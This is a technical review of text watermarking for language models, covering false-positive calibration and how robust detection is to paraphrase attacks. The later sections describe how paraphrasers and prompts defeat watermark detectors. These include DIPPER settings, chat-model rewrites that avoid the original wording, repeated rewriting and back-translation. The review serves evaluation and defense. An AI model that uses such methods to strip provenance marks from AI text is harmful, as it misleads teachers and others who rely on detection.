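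The z-tests flagged far more unwatermarked texts than the theory predicted, and the thresholds were especially unreliable at low false-positive rates. Accurate p-values would fall below 0.01 for 1% of unwatermarked texts, below 0.02 for 2%, and so on, but these did not. A longer context brought the false-positive rates closer to the theory. Fernandez and colleagues judged that the context would have to be much longer than eight tokens for the p-values to be reliable, but editing would easily disrupt such a watermark.

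One cause was the normal approximation. If each token is green independently with probability γ, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, which the z-test approximates with a normal curve. At γ = 0.25, the normal curve underestimates the probability of high counts. A 256-token text needs at least 92 green tokens to score above 4, which has an exact probability of about 6.5 in 100,000, twice the nominal rate. A 25-token text needs at least 15, which has a probability of about 21 in 100,000, almost seven times the nominal rate.

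The other cause was repetition. The key and the preceding tokens determine the green list, so the detector gets the same result each time the same window of tokens recurs. Suppose the context width is 2 and a 256-token text contains one three-token sequence 60 times. The final token of that sequence is green for one key in four. With such a key, the text has about 109 green tokens instead of the expected 64, and z ≈ 6.5 because the detector treats one random result as 60 independent ones.

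Fernandez and colleagues describe a Wikipedia entry on *Nesothrips*, a genus of small insects. After an ordinary opening sentence, the text repeats the line-break tokens of a list over and over. With γ = 0.25 and a context width of 2, the entry's p-value was 10⁻²¹. Taken literally, this means an unwatermarked text would score that high once in a billion trillion tries. No sensible threshold would have prevented this false positive, because it came from the scoring rule.

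### Exact tests and repeated windows

Fernandez and colleagues replaced the z-test with exact tests. For KGW, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with T trials and success probability γ is at least as large as the number of green tokens observed. For the exponential scheme, the score s is a sum of T terms, and in unwatermarked text it follows a gamma distribution:

p = Γ(T, s) / Γ(T)

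Γ(T, s) is the upper incomplete gamma function, which measures the part of the distribution above s. Both formulas hold for texts of any length if the tokens are independent.

The exact tests reduced the excess false positives but did not eliminate them, because they still counted repeated windows as new evidence. Fernandez and colleagues then tried two ways of ignoring repeats. One skips a token if its context has already appeared in the text. The other skips it only if the context and the token have already appeared together, which leaves more tokens to score. The original KGW paper already included the second rule, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues had not tested its effect.

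With the exact tests and the second rule, the measured false-positive rates matched the theoretical ones at every context width except zero, where every position uses the same green list, as in Unigram. There, the measured rate was still slightly too high.

Ignoring repeats also leaves less evidence in watermarked text. In chatbot answers, the detector scored about 150 tokens per text on average when the context was one or four tokens long, but only about 100 when the list was fixed. The older z-test therefore has an unfair advantage over the corrected test at the same nominal threshold, because it counts more tokens and allows more false positives than it should.

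Even a million tests are too few to check very low false-positive rates. They should produce about ten false positives at a rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about one at a rate of 1 in a million. Fernandez and colleagues say that their statistical tests control the rate even below 1 in a million, but the evidence at that level comes mostly from the formula.

*Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) confirms that repetition raises the type I error rate at a nominal 5% level. It also gives examples of repeated phrases in classic literature, so the problem is not limited to lists. Zhao and colleagues proposed a detector for Unigram that counts each distinct token once. They tested it on 6,200 unwatermarked texts with several green lists, and the false-positive rates agreed well with theory. That sample is probably too small to show the slight excess that Fernandez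 and colleagues found for fixed green lists.

Some recent papers check false positives on a similar scale to *Three Bricks*. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, and *VOW* (2026) uses a million texts of 255 tokens from C4. Both compare the measured false-positive rate at each threshold with the nominal rate. Many other papers still use a few hundred negatives.

### What a small sample can support

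If 5 of 500 negatives score above the threshold, the measured false-positive rate is 1%, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The uncertainty is about the same if the researcher chooses the threshold so that exactly five negatives exceed it. The measured rate is then 1% by construction, so the researcher needs new texts to check whether it is accurate.

The relative precision of a measured false-positive rate depends on the number of false positives observed, not on the number of texts tested. Five false positives give a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.3 times the measured rate, and 100 give one from about 0.8 to 1.2 times. Measuring a lower rate with the same relative precision therefore requires many more unwatermarked texts.

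| Target false-positive rate | Negatives needed if none is flagged | Negatives for 5 expected false positives | Negatives for 100 expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 | 500,000 | 10 million |

The second column gives the number of unwatermarked texts that must be tested without a false positive to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the target. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, 3,000 such texts will produce three false positives on average, and only about one sample in twenty will contain none.

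With 500 negatives, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to half a false positive, so the sample is too small to set the threshold. Reporting detection at 0.1% requires at least several thousand negatives, or a theoretical threshold that someone has checked on a large sample.

Finding no false positives in a small sample doesn't establish that the false-positive rate is very low. In one test of *TANGO* (2026), a scheme for diffusion language models, which can fill in a text's tokens in any order, none of 500 unwatermarked C4 texts scored above z = 4. The exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate still reached 0.74%, more than 200 times the nominal rate of 3 in 100,000. The texts' scores averaged −0.46 instead of 0, which suggests that the threshold is cautious for this kind of text, but the count of false positives can't confirm it.

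*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) set a theoretical threshold of 2.326, for a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, and tested it on 300 unwatermarked texts. A variant of KGW flagged six texts (2.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%), and Unigram flagged one (0.3%, roughly 0.01% to 1.8%). Both intervals include 1%, so the test gives no good reason to think that the threshold is wrong for either method or that Unigram has fewer false positives.

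A false-positive rate measured on the same negatives used to set the threshold will match the target by construction, so checking the threshold requires a separate set. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) set its thresholds on 4,000 human-written C4 texts and tested them on 1,000 others. The two methods it compares flagged 0.90% and 1.20% of the new texts, which is as close to 1% as can be expected from a sample of 1,000. Both sets came from C4, so the test doesn't show how the thresholds would work on essays or code.

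### Choosing the unwatermarked texts

The false-positive rate on human text measures the risk to people who wrote without AI. Unwatermarked output from the same model shares the model's vocabulary and style, so it shows whether the detector responds to the watermark itself. Paraphrased unwatermarked text is the closest match for paraphrased watermarked text. If the paraphraser's word choices or list formats raise the scores, they raise them in both sets, and the researcher won't mistake that increase for a surviving watermark.

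*WoE Wrote It?* (Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) compares several kinds of negatives. Its scheme trains a watermark into the weights of a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The scheme uses one fixed green list, and its detector compares the number of green tokens with the number expected from the unwatermarked model.

For each model, they collected about 1,000 texts from each of four sources: the unwatermarked model, the same model after further training (fine-tuning), a model from another family, and human writers. They first set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using only the unwatermarked model's text. The table shows the share of texts from each source that this threshold flagged for two models.

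| Source of innocent text | OLMoE | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The unwatermarked model | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Human writers | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| A model from another family | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| A fine-tuned version of the model | 4.5% | 3.2% |

The average score was near zero for every source, but scores varied more for the other three sources than for the model's own output, so the threshold was too low for them. A paper that used only the model's own output as negatives would have reported a 1% false-positive rate for a detector that flagged up to 4.7% of human text.

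Te Lintelo and colleagues solved this by calculating a 1% threshold for each source and using the highest of the four. Pooling all the texts would have controlled only the average false-positive rate, which depends on how many texts each source contributes. Across six combinations of model and key, the highest threshold came from the fine-tuned model three times, human text twice and the other model family once. On new texts, the average false-positive rates for these three sources were between 0.4% and 1.3% in all eight models tested.

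In their paraphrase test, a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paraphrased both the watermarked texts and a control set of innocent texts, and the detector kept its original thresholds. It flagged at most 1.1% of the paraphrased innocent texts, even for the worst combination of key and source. For this scheme and this paraphraser, rewording did not noticeably increase false positives, so the watermark had survived in the paraphrased watermarked texts that the detector caught.

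The result may not hold for other paraphrasers, because even a change in how a model picks its words can raise the false-positive rate. When OLMoE and DeepSeek wrote unwatermarked text by always picking the most probable next token, the same thresholds flagged up to 5.5% of the text from OLMoE and 4.8% from DeepSeek. The fixed list again spread the scores more widely than the thresholds allowed for. A paraphrase test therefore needs paraphrased negatives made with the same paraphraser and settings as the attack.

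### One key and many texts

A theoretical p-value is calculated over random keys, so a 1% threshold means that, for any given unwatermarked text, about 1% of possible keys would flag it. But a developer normally picks one key and applies it to millions of texts. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human text, and the other 10% each flag 10% of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a developer who picks one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%.

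They measured the rate separately for 1,000 keys on 12 collections of text, usually with 10,000 texts of up to 1,000 tokens each. They set the threshold for a nominal rate of 1% and called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection. With 10,000 texts, sampling error would rarely push a good key above 1.5%. Their KGW detector already included the fixes from *Three Bricks*, since it used the exact binomial test and ignored repeated pairs of context and token.

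Dao and colleagues tested schemes that companies now use. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic uses it in its Claude models. OpenAI offers its own scheme, textGrain, to developers and has added it to its coding agent Codex in the EU. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report. They also tested two SynthID-Text detectors. One averages the tournament values and has a theoretical threshold. The other, the Bayesian detector, uses a learned score and needs an empirical threshold. The researchers suspect that Google uses the Bayesian detector but could not confirm it.

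For each scheme, the table gives results from whichever collection had the highest figure.

| Scheme | Average rate over all keys | Bad keys, theoretical threshold | Bad keys, threshold set on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.90% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Exponential scheme | 0.95% | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| SynthID-Text, average score | 0.99% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| SynthID-Text, Bayesian detector | no theoretical threshold | no theoretical threshold | 100% |
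| textGrain | 1.00% | 4.5% | 5.3% |

The average rates are all at or just below 1%, so a test on the pooled keys would have shown no problem. *Three Bricks* pooled the results from ten keys.

Bad keys arise because unwatermarked texts have phrases in common. In KGW with a context of one token, the previous token determines the green list, and "the" comes before a large share of English nouns. If a key happens to put many common nouns on the list that follows "the", it raises the score of almost every English text. Ignoring repeats within a text doesn't help, because the same word pairs appear across texts.

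Any particular context occurs much less often when contexts are longer. Dao and colleagues tested a simplified KGW on C4 and found that 11.8% of keys were bad with a one-token context, but none were with a four-token context. On Python code, which contains long identical passages such as licence notices, the share fell from 8.1% to 1.6%. Since a longer context also makes the watermark easier to remove by paraphrase, a scheme with a short context may do better in a paraphrase test but have less reliable false-positive rates.

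An empirical threshold for the chosen key corrects the key's bias, but only on text similar to the text used to set it. After Dao and colleagues set each key's threshold on 10,000 C4 passages, almost no key was bad on other C4 passages. On code, KGW did worse with these thresholds than with the theoretical one. With the Bayesian SynthID-Text detector, every key was bad on code, and the average key flagged more than a third of it. Dao and colleagues also set thresholds on web text from one year and tested them on text from later years. The share of bad keys for KGW and the exponential scheme grew steadily with the time gap.

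### Fixed lists and long texts

With a fixed green list, the key has a stronger effect because a common word is either green everywhere or red everywhere. Suppose one word makes up 4% of all tokens and γ is 0.25. If the key makes that word green, the expected share of green tokens rises from 25% to 28%. In a 256-token text this adds about 1.1 to the average z, so a threshold with a nominal false-positive rate of 1% flags about 12% of unwatermarked texts. Counting each distinct token once reduces the effect, but the most common words still appear in nearly every text. Testing Unigram with one key may therefore give a false-positive rate much too high or too low for the scheme in general.

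Some biases are the same for every key. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) tests a scheme with a learned green list that does not depend on the key. In human text, 28% to 31% of the scored units were green instead of the expected 25%, so every theoretical p-value was too small. The paper therefore sets its thresholds from the scores of unwatermarked text, pooled over 100 keys. Pooling gives a good estimate of the scheme's typical false-positive rate, but the rate for a particular key may still differ.

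Even a small bias matters in long texts. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, give the example of a key that raises the share of green tokens in unwatermarked text from 50% to 50.5%. This raises the average z by 0.01 × √T, where T is the number of tokens. At a nominal rate of 1%, the detector would flag about 1.5% of unwatermarked texts at 256 tokens, 9% at 10,000 tokens and 80% at 100,000 tokens. A threshold that works for essays could therefore be useless for whole books. For short texts, the problem is that the normal approximation is least accurate.

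They solved this by testing 50 keys for each combination of tokenizer and scheme on 100 unwatermarked texts of about 200 tokens, then choosing the key whose p-values were closest to the expected uniform distribution. They then checked the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. This larger check is necessary because the 100 texts contain only about 20,000 tokens. In a sample that size, the share of green tokens varies by about 0.35 percentage points by chance, so a bias of half a point could easily go unnoticed. They excluded fixed lists from their experiments, partly because these broke the theoretical assumptions.

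Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold that doesn't require a sample. For a target false-positive rate of α, they flag a text only if its p-value is at most α²/4, which is 0.0025% for a 1% target. If the average false-positive rate over all keys is at most 0.0025%, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because otherwise those keys alone would push the average over 0.0025%. The chance of either drawing one of these bad keys or wrongly flagging a text with a good one is therefore at most 1%. With this threshold, they found no bad keys in any scheme with a theoretical p-value, even on code.

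For KGW, a p-value of 0.0025% corresponds to a z of about 4.06, close to the usual threshold of 4. The nominal false-positive rate at that threshold, 3 in 100,000, is only an average over keys. For individual keys, the threshold guarantees a rate of about 0.6% or lower for all but about 0.6% of them, though most will have much lower rates.

The stricter threshold had little effect on unedited 1,000-token texts, where KGW's true-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 99.3%. Dao and colleagues found a larger loss on shorter texts. The loss should also be larger on paraphrased texts, which contain less evidence of the watermark. In the normal model with σ = 1 and an AUC of 0.90, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 4.06 reduces the true-positive rate from 30% to about 1%. A developer who wants a guarantee for one unknown key may therefore have to give up detecting most paraphrased text. Checking the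 actual key on a large and varied sample reduces detection less, but the result applies only to text like the sample.

### Searching for one key among many

A detector that identifies users by their own keys has to try every key and keep the lowest p-value. With M independent keys, the chance that at least one of them gives an unwatermarked text a p-value of p or lower is:

1 − (1 − p)^M

A detector that tests 100 keys, each at a 1% threshold, will flag 63% of unwatermarked texts. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the required z rises from 2.33 with one key to about 4.3 with 1,000 keys and 5.6 with a million. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, these thresholds correspond to about 64, 76 and 84 green tokens, compared with 50 expected by chance.

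*Three Bricks* includes this correction. Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, and extrapolated the results to larger numbers of keys. With the overall false-positive rate fixed at 1 in a million, KGW identified the right user for 69% of unparaphrased texts when there were 10 possible users and 55% when there were 10,000. The correction controls false positives, but the detector misses more watermarked texts as the number of users grows.

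Without a corrected threshold, false positives increase with the number of keys. Fu and Russell, in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, tested a detector that compares the best score among all keys with a threshold chosen on a development set. Its false-positive rate rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. Both rates are too high for practical use, partly because the tuning did not hold the false-positive rate at a fixed value.

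One proposed method uses some tokens to show that a text is watermarked and the rest to identify the user. The detector checks the first group with a single key, so adding users does not add comparisons at that step. In the main test, with 1,000 possible users, this reduced the false-positive rate from 23.1% to 10.9%. The share of texts for which the detector correctly identified both the watermark and the user also fell, from 75.4% to 71.5%, because fewer tokens were available to identify the user.

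## Choosing the paraphraser and checking its output

Even with a well-calibrated threshold, a detector's true-positive rate after paraphrase depends on who rewrites the text and how thoroughly. Rewriting every sentence may remove a watermark completely, but it may also garble the text, and an attacker gains little from evading a detector if the text no longer makes the same point. Researchers testing robustness therefore need to describe the attacker and check its output.

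### What an attacker model fixes

An attacker model describes what the attacker knows and can do. For paraphrase tests, it covers what they know about the watermark scheme, what access they have to the detector, how strong their rewriting model is and how much effort they will put in.

Studies differ a good deal in how much the attacker knows about the watermarking scheme. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested an attacker who has only the text and the prompt that produced it. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, also gave the attacker samples of watermarked and unwatermarked text, but no way to reproduce the watermark or query the detector. The attacker knows more when the watermark is in the weights of a model that leaks. Te Lintelo and colleagues assumed a thief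 who has the watermarked model and understands the method, but lacks the secret seed and the unwatermarked original.

In most paraphrase tests, these differences in attacker knowledge do not affect the result, because the paraphraser uses none of that knowledge. The measured detection rate therefore applies to a naive attacker. An attacker who knows the scheme could always use the same paraphraser, so the rate is at best an upper limit on detection against such an attacker.

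Access to the detector matters far more. In the *OpenMarkX* tests, rewriting with that access cut the true-positive rate at a nominal 1% false-positive rate to 0% for KGW and 3% for OpenMark, the platform's own scheme.

Liang and colleagues also assume that the attacker's rewriting model is weaker than the watermarked one. They reason, much as Kirchenbauer and colleagues do, that someone with a better model would not need the watermarked one. But people don't always choose tools that way. A student might ask a watermarked assistant for an essay because it is convenient, then run the essay through a free rewriting model. Researchers often drop the assumption. For example, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite text from OPT-1.3B, a much weaker model.

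Effort means how many times the attacker rewrites each text and how much work they put into checking the result. Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text once. Liang and colleagues allowed up to five rounds in one experiment, and *OpenMarkX* includes a test with three. A rate measured after one rewrite is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with five.

### How DIPPER works

Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, the paraphraser that most later watermark papers use, because existing tools were poorly suited to long texts. They surveyed 25 papers on paraphrase generation from 2018 to 2022. Only three mentioned paraphrasing more than one sentence, and none of the models could merge or split sentences or use the surrounding text.

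DIPPER is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder reads the whole input, and the decoder writes the output one token at a time. Krishna and colleagues built it by fine-tuning T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on paraphrases made as follows.

1. They took novels with more than one English translation, already aligned by paragraph. Two translations of the same paragraph have roughly the same meaning in different words.
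2. They matched the sentences of the two versions by similarity of meaning. One sentence could match two, since translators divide sentences differently.
3. They chose a few consecutive sentences in one version as the target and took the matching sentences from the other version as the source.
4. They shuffled the source sentences and calculated two numbers: how much the wording of source and target differed, and how much the order of their shared words differed.
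5. They trained the model to produce the target from the shuffled source, given the two numbers and the text on either side of the target.

The training set has 6.3 million pairs of passages, each labelled with two scores. Lexical diversity is based on how many words the passages share. If two passages of 50 words share 20 of them, the overlap is 40% and the lexical diversity is about 60. Order diversity is based on Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares how often pairs of words appear in the same order in both passages. Both scores are rounded to multiples of 20 between 0 and 100.

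Because the model was trained with these numbers, a user can set them afterwards. With a setting of 60/20, the user requests a lexical change of 60 and an order change of 20. The user can also supply the prompt or the neighbouring paragraphs, which helps the model choose pronouns and keep the text coherent. In their attacks, Krishna and colleagues gave DIPPER three sentences at a time, along with the prompt and the part already rewritten.

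A second version of DIPPER was trained without context to measure how much context helps. GPT-3.5 calculated how predictable each version's output was after the prompt, a rough measure of fluency. The version with context produced more predictable text in 58% of cases at the mildest setting and 71% at 60/60. Rewriting three sentences at once produced more predictable text than rewriting one at a time in 71% to 83% of cases.

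They then tested KGW on 300-token continuations of Wikipedia text, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With GPT-2 XL as the base model, the detector caught every text before paraphrase. After paraphrase, it caught 97.1% at 20/0, 85.8% at 40/0, 68.9% at 60/0 and 57.2% at 60/60. The figures for OPT-13B were a few points lower.

DIPPER became the default for both practical and scientific reasons. Krishna and colleagues released the model and code, so anyone can run the same paraphraser without paying a company that may later change or withdraw it. Its output carries no watermark, and its controls let researchers plot detection against the amount of rewriting. Several groups, including Zhao and colleagues and Kirchenbauer and colleagues, had used it by the time the paper was revised.

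### Why a result needs its DIPPER settings

Liang and colleagues tested seven schemes against six DIPPER settings. The table gives the true-positive rates for four of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Word change / order change | KGW | Unigram | Kuditipudi and colleagues | Exponential scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/0 | 95.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| 40/0 | 85.8% | 91.6% | 96.2% | 84.7% |
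| 60/0 | 55.0% | 84.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| 40/20 | 74.6% | 89.4% | 91.4% | 78.5% |
| 60/20 | 40.6% | 84.6% | 68.6% | 37.8% |
| 60/40 | 54.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 46.0% |

Unigram has the lowest detection rate of the four at 20/0 but, because its green list is fixed, the highest at 60/0. A paper could therefore honestly report that Unigram is slightly less robust than KGW if it tested only mild paraphrase, or far more robust if it tested only heavy paraphrase.

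Some schemes also fail suddenly. SIR, which uses a neural network to decide which tokens to favour, went from 81.4% at 40/0 to 5.0% at 60/0, so it would have looked robust in a test that stopped at 40/0.

The order dial is a less dependable measure of attack strength. KGW, the exponential scheme and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues all did worse at 60/20 than at 60/40, although 60/40 asks for more reordering. The dials set targets, and the text the model produces may differ more or less than requested. An evaluator can check this by measuring word overlap and word order in the output. UPV, the scheme with a neural detector, gave even odder results, with a rate of 5.7% at 40/0 and 64.5% at 60/0. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the instability of the neural network, and the figures are probably not useful for ranking UPV against other schemes.

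The same paraphraser settings can give different results. KGW's detection rate at 60/0 was 68.9% in Krishna and colleagues' test on GPT-2 XL and 55.0% in the table above. Liang and colleagues' main comparison used another base model and academic text, and the rate there had already fallen to 66.7% at a word change of 20 and to 48.5% at 40.

A usable report of a DIPPER test gives the lexical and order diversity settings, the number of sentences DIPPER rewrote at once, the context it received and the number of attempts per text. The number of sentences limits the effect of the order setting, because if DIPPER gets one sentence at a time, it can rearrange words within that sentence but cannot move sentences.

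### Sentence-level tools, translation and people

Pegasus and Parrot, two paraphrasers common in watermark research, rewrite one sentence at a time. They seldom merge or split sentences and never move them. Li and colleagues compared them with DIPPER and GPT-3.5, which can restructure a whole passage. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1% for text from OPT-1.3B, with prompts from the C4 web dataset.

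| Scheme | No paraphrase | Pegasus | Parrot | DIPPER | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 36.8% | 43.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| SemStamp | 84.2% | 47.1% | 53.4% | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| PMark | 94.8% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| AliMark | 99.2% | 69.6% | 83.6% | 37.0% | 36.0% |

The last three are sentence-level schemes, and sentence-by-sentence paraphrase favors them because it preserves the division into sentences that their watermarks rely on. DIPPER and GPT-3.5 cut PMark's detection rate to less than a third of the original, but PMark would seem to have largely solved the paraphrase problem if it were tested only on Pegasus and Parrot.

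KGW is missing from the table because its detection rate was 1% or lower after every paraphraser, even Pegasus. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.5, which is no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the 57% that Krishna and colleagues measured at DIPPER's harshest setting. Differences between the paraphrasers can't explain a gap that large, so the two groups probably configured KGW or its detector differently.

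Back-translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and back, needs no special paraphraser. Its effect depends on the translator and the language. Liang and colleagues back-translated texts through French with Meta's Seamless-M4T v2. KGW's true-positive rate fell from 99.3% to 22.2% and SynthID-Text's from 99.8% to 23.2%, but Unigram's was still 92.1%. In the same comparison, DIPPER at a word change of 40 reduced KGW's rate much less than back-translation did.

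The scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues kept 97.8% after translation, compared with 73.8% after DIPPER at 40. Liang and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable to translation than to DIPPER, and attribute this to the shorter texts that translation tends to produce. Their table shows the opposite, and it is more reliable than their description unless one of its figures is wrong.

Human writers are the most realistic paraphrasers but the hardest to standardise, since two people given the same passage will change it by very different amounts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues included human rewriting in their reliability study, where detection depended heavily on the length of the text. Most other groups use only machines, which are cheap and can rewrite thousands of texts in the same way.

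### Rewriting with general chat models

A general chat model can rewrite a whole document on request, and is what most people would use. For each watermarking scheme, Liang and colleagues took 100 texts that the detector had already flagged and asked ChatGPT to paraphrase them at a similar length. After one rewrite, the detection rate was below 30% for every scheme. After a few rounds of paraphrasing, it was below 15% even for the more resilient schemes, such as Unigram and the exponential scheme.

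The test used only texts that the detector had caught, so each scheme started at 100%, and the figures, like an attack success rate, leave out texts the detector missed before paraphrasing. With 100 texts, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is small compared with the fall from 100%. Liang and colleagues note that such a strong rewriter may fall outside their attacker model. That fairly describes what they set out to test, but it is a weak reason for a developer to dismiss the result.

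Tests from 2026 use newer models and show that the prompt can matter as much as the model. Huo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite whole documents under two prompts, one that only asked for a rewrite and one that also asked the model to avoid the original's words and phrases. They also tested translation with the same model. The table shows the true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate for book-summary text from Mistral-Small-3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model.

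| Scheme | No paraphrase | Plain rewrite | Rewrite in new wording | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 100% | 64.0% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| Exponential scheme | 99.8% | 38.2% | 17.2% | 29.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| k-SemStamp | 98.6% | 61.7% | 43.1% | 65.9% |
| PMark | 98.0% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 77.0% |
| SAMark | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |

The second prompt roughly halved the rates of the three token-level schemes at the top of the table, while PMark, a sentence-level scheme, did slightly better under it. KGW beats PMark on a plain rewrite but trails it by 23 points when the rewrite avoids the original wording. On C4 text from the same base model, KGW fell from 77.7% under the plain prompt to 29.0% under the second, while PMark rose from 40.0% to 48.9%.

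Huo and colleagues tested their own scheme, SAMark. It ties the watermark to each sentence's meaning alone, so reordering sentences does not disturb it. Its lead is large enough to be credible even after allowing for considerable bias from testing their own work. But the comparison leaves out Unigram, which did best among the token-level schemes under heavy DIPPER paraphrase, and AliMark, which also targets restructured text.

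The *OpenMarkX* test used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model smaller than DIPPER, to rewrite 200-token texts from LLaMA-3-8B. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, KGW's true-positive rate was 83% before paraphrase, 25% after one rewrite and 12% after three. OpenMark's rates were 92%, 32% and 17%. KGW's rate before paraphrase was lower than usual because the researchers had trained the watermark into the model's weights, which gives a weaker signal than adding it during generation.

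The first round of rewriting removed about 70% of KGW's detections, and the next two rounds together removed about half of the rest. For each scheme, some texts stayed detectable through all three rounds, perhaps because they contained names and fixed phrases that the rewriter kept each time.

### Whether DIPPER alone is still enough

In Li and colleagues' table, the results for DIPPER and GPT-3.5 were within about 2 points of each other for four schemes. The main exception in that experiment was an exponential scheme, with 21.0% after DIPPER and 6.2% after GPT-3.5. On this evidence, DIPPER was a reasonable stand-in for a chat model of its own generation.

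Evidence about newer models is less direct, because few papers test DIPPER and a current model on the same texts with the same measure. *OpenMarkX* tests both but reports only ROC-AUC for DIPPER, which is 0.86 for KGW at 60/0 and 0.84 at 60/20. In the normal model from earlier, an AUC of 0.86 is compatible with a true-positive rate at 1% FPR of about 1% to 64%. The 25% rate after paraphrasing with Qwen3.5-9B lies inside that range, so these results cannot show which paraphraser reduced detection more.

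Newer models aren't automatically stronger attackers. KGW's 64.0% detection rate after a plain GPT-4.1-mini rewrite is higher than its rate at several DIPPER settings in other studies. A modern model asked only for a rewrite may make conservative changes, but it will change more if instructed to. DIPPER was trained to change wording and order, up to a few sentences at a time. A chat model can also reorganise a whole argument, and a user can describe the kind of change in ordinary language.

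DIPPER is still worth running because its fixed weights and known settings allow comparison with several years of earlier results, but it is no longer enough on its own. To learn how a watermark will hold up in use, a developer also needs to test it against at least one current model that rewrites whole documents. The tests need both a plain rewriting prompt and one that asks for new wording, because the ranking of schemes can change between the two prompts. An AUC or true-positive rate "after DIPPER", with no settings reported and no second paraphraser, is weak evidence about robustness in 2026.

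### When the paraphraser has its own watermark

Some commercial services, such as Google's Gemini, now watermark their output, so an evaluator who uses one as the paraphraser may add a second watermark on top of the one being tested.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Overlap*, call this watermark collision and measure its effect. They watermarked LLaMA-2-13B outputs of up to 128 tokens, then paraphrased them with and without a second watermark. The table gives their detection scores for the original watermark, out of 100. All watermarks used a weak setting (δ = 2 for KGW).

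| Original watermark | Before paraphrase | Paraphraser without a watermark | Paraphraser with KGW | Paraphraser with Unigram | Paraphraser with SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 41.1 | 3.4 |
| Unigram | 95.4 | 49.3 | 37.0 | 26.6 | 22.3 |

In every combination, the same paraphraser weakened the original watermark more when it carried a watermark of its own. This is probably because the second watermark pushes the paraphraser towards words it favours where the paraphraser would otherwise have copied the original, so fewer runs of the original text survive. When a paraphraser with SIR rewrote KGW text, the KGW score fell to 3.4, while SIR's own detector scored 90.1. Luo and colleagues found that the two watermarks generally compete, and the stronger one tends to remain detectable.

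A paraphraser with a hidden watermark makes a scheme look more fragile than an unmarked paraphraser would, and the evaluator may not know that the watermark is there. Such a paraphraser may be a poor choice for an attacker, though, because the rewritten text carries another company's watermark, and a teacher who checks for several companies' watermarks could still flag it.

If the paraphraser adds the same watermark with the same key, the detector will flag the rewritten text because it is new output from the watermarked system. Krishna and colleagues avoided this by requiring a paraphraser different from the watermarked model. An unwatermarked open model gives the clearest measurement of how much of the original watermark survives. A commercial service represents casual use more realistically, but only if the evaluator records the service, its version and whether it watermarks its output.

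### Checking that the meaning survived

Researchers usually check a rewrite by computing an automatic similarity score between it and the original. Krishna and colleagues used P-SP, which averages the learned word representations in each text and compares the two averages. To interpret the score, they also computed it for random paragraphs from the same book, which averaged 0.09 although they shared a topic, and for two human translations of the same paragraph, which scored 0.76. They counted a rewrite as faithful if it scored above 0.76.

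By this test, DIPPER kept the meaning of GPT-2 XL text in 99.2% of rewrites at 20/0, 96.9% at 60/0 and 94.3% at 60/60. The cut-off is the average score for human pairs, so many genuine human paraphrases would fail it. DIPPER's output stays closer to its source than two translators' versions usually are to each other. This is evidence of its accuracy, but it also suggests that a determined human could change the text more and still keep the meaning.

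People judged the rewrites less generously. Krishna and colleagues hired three English teachers or editors to rate 60 rewrites on a five-point scale. The rewrites were made without reordering, 20 at each of three lexical settings. A score of 5 meant the rewrite was approximately equivalent to the source, and a 4 meant it differed only in minor facts.

| DIPPER setting | Rewrites of GPT-2 XL text that pass the P-SP cut-off | Human ratings of 4 or 5 |
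|---|---|---|
| 20/0 | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| 40/0 | 98.4% | 78.3% |
| 60/0 | 96.9% | 70.0% |

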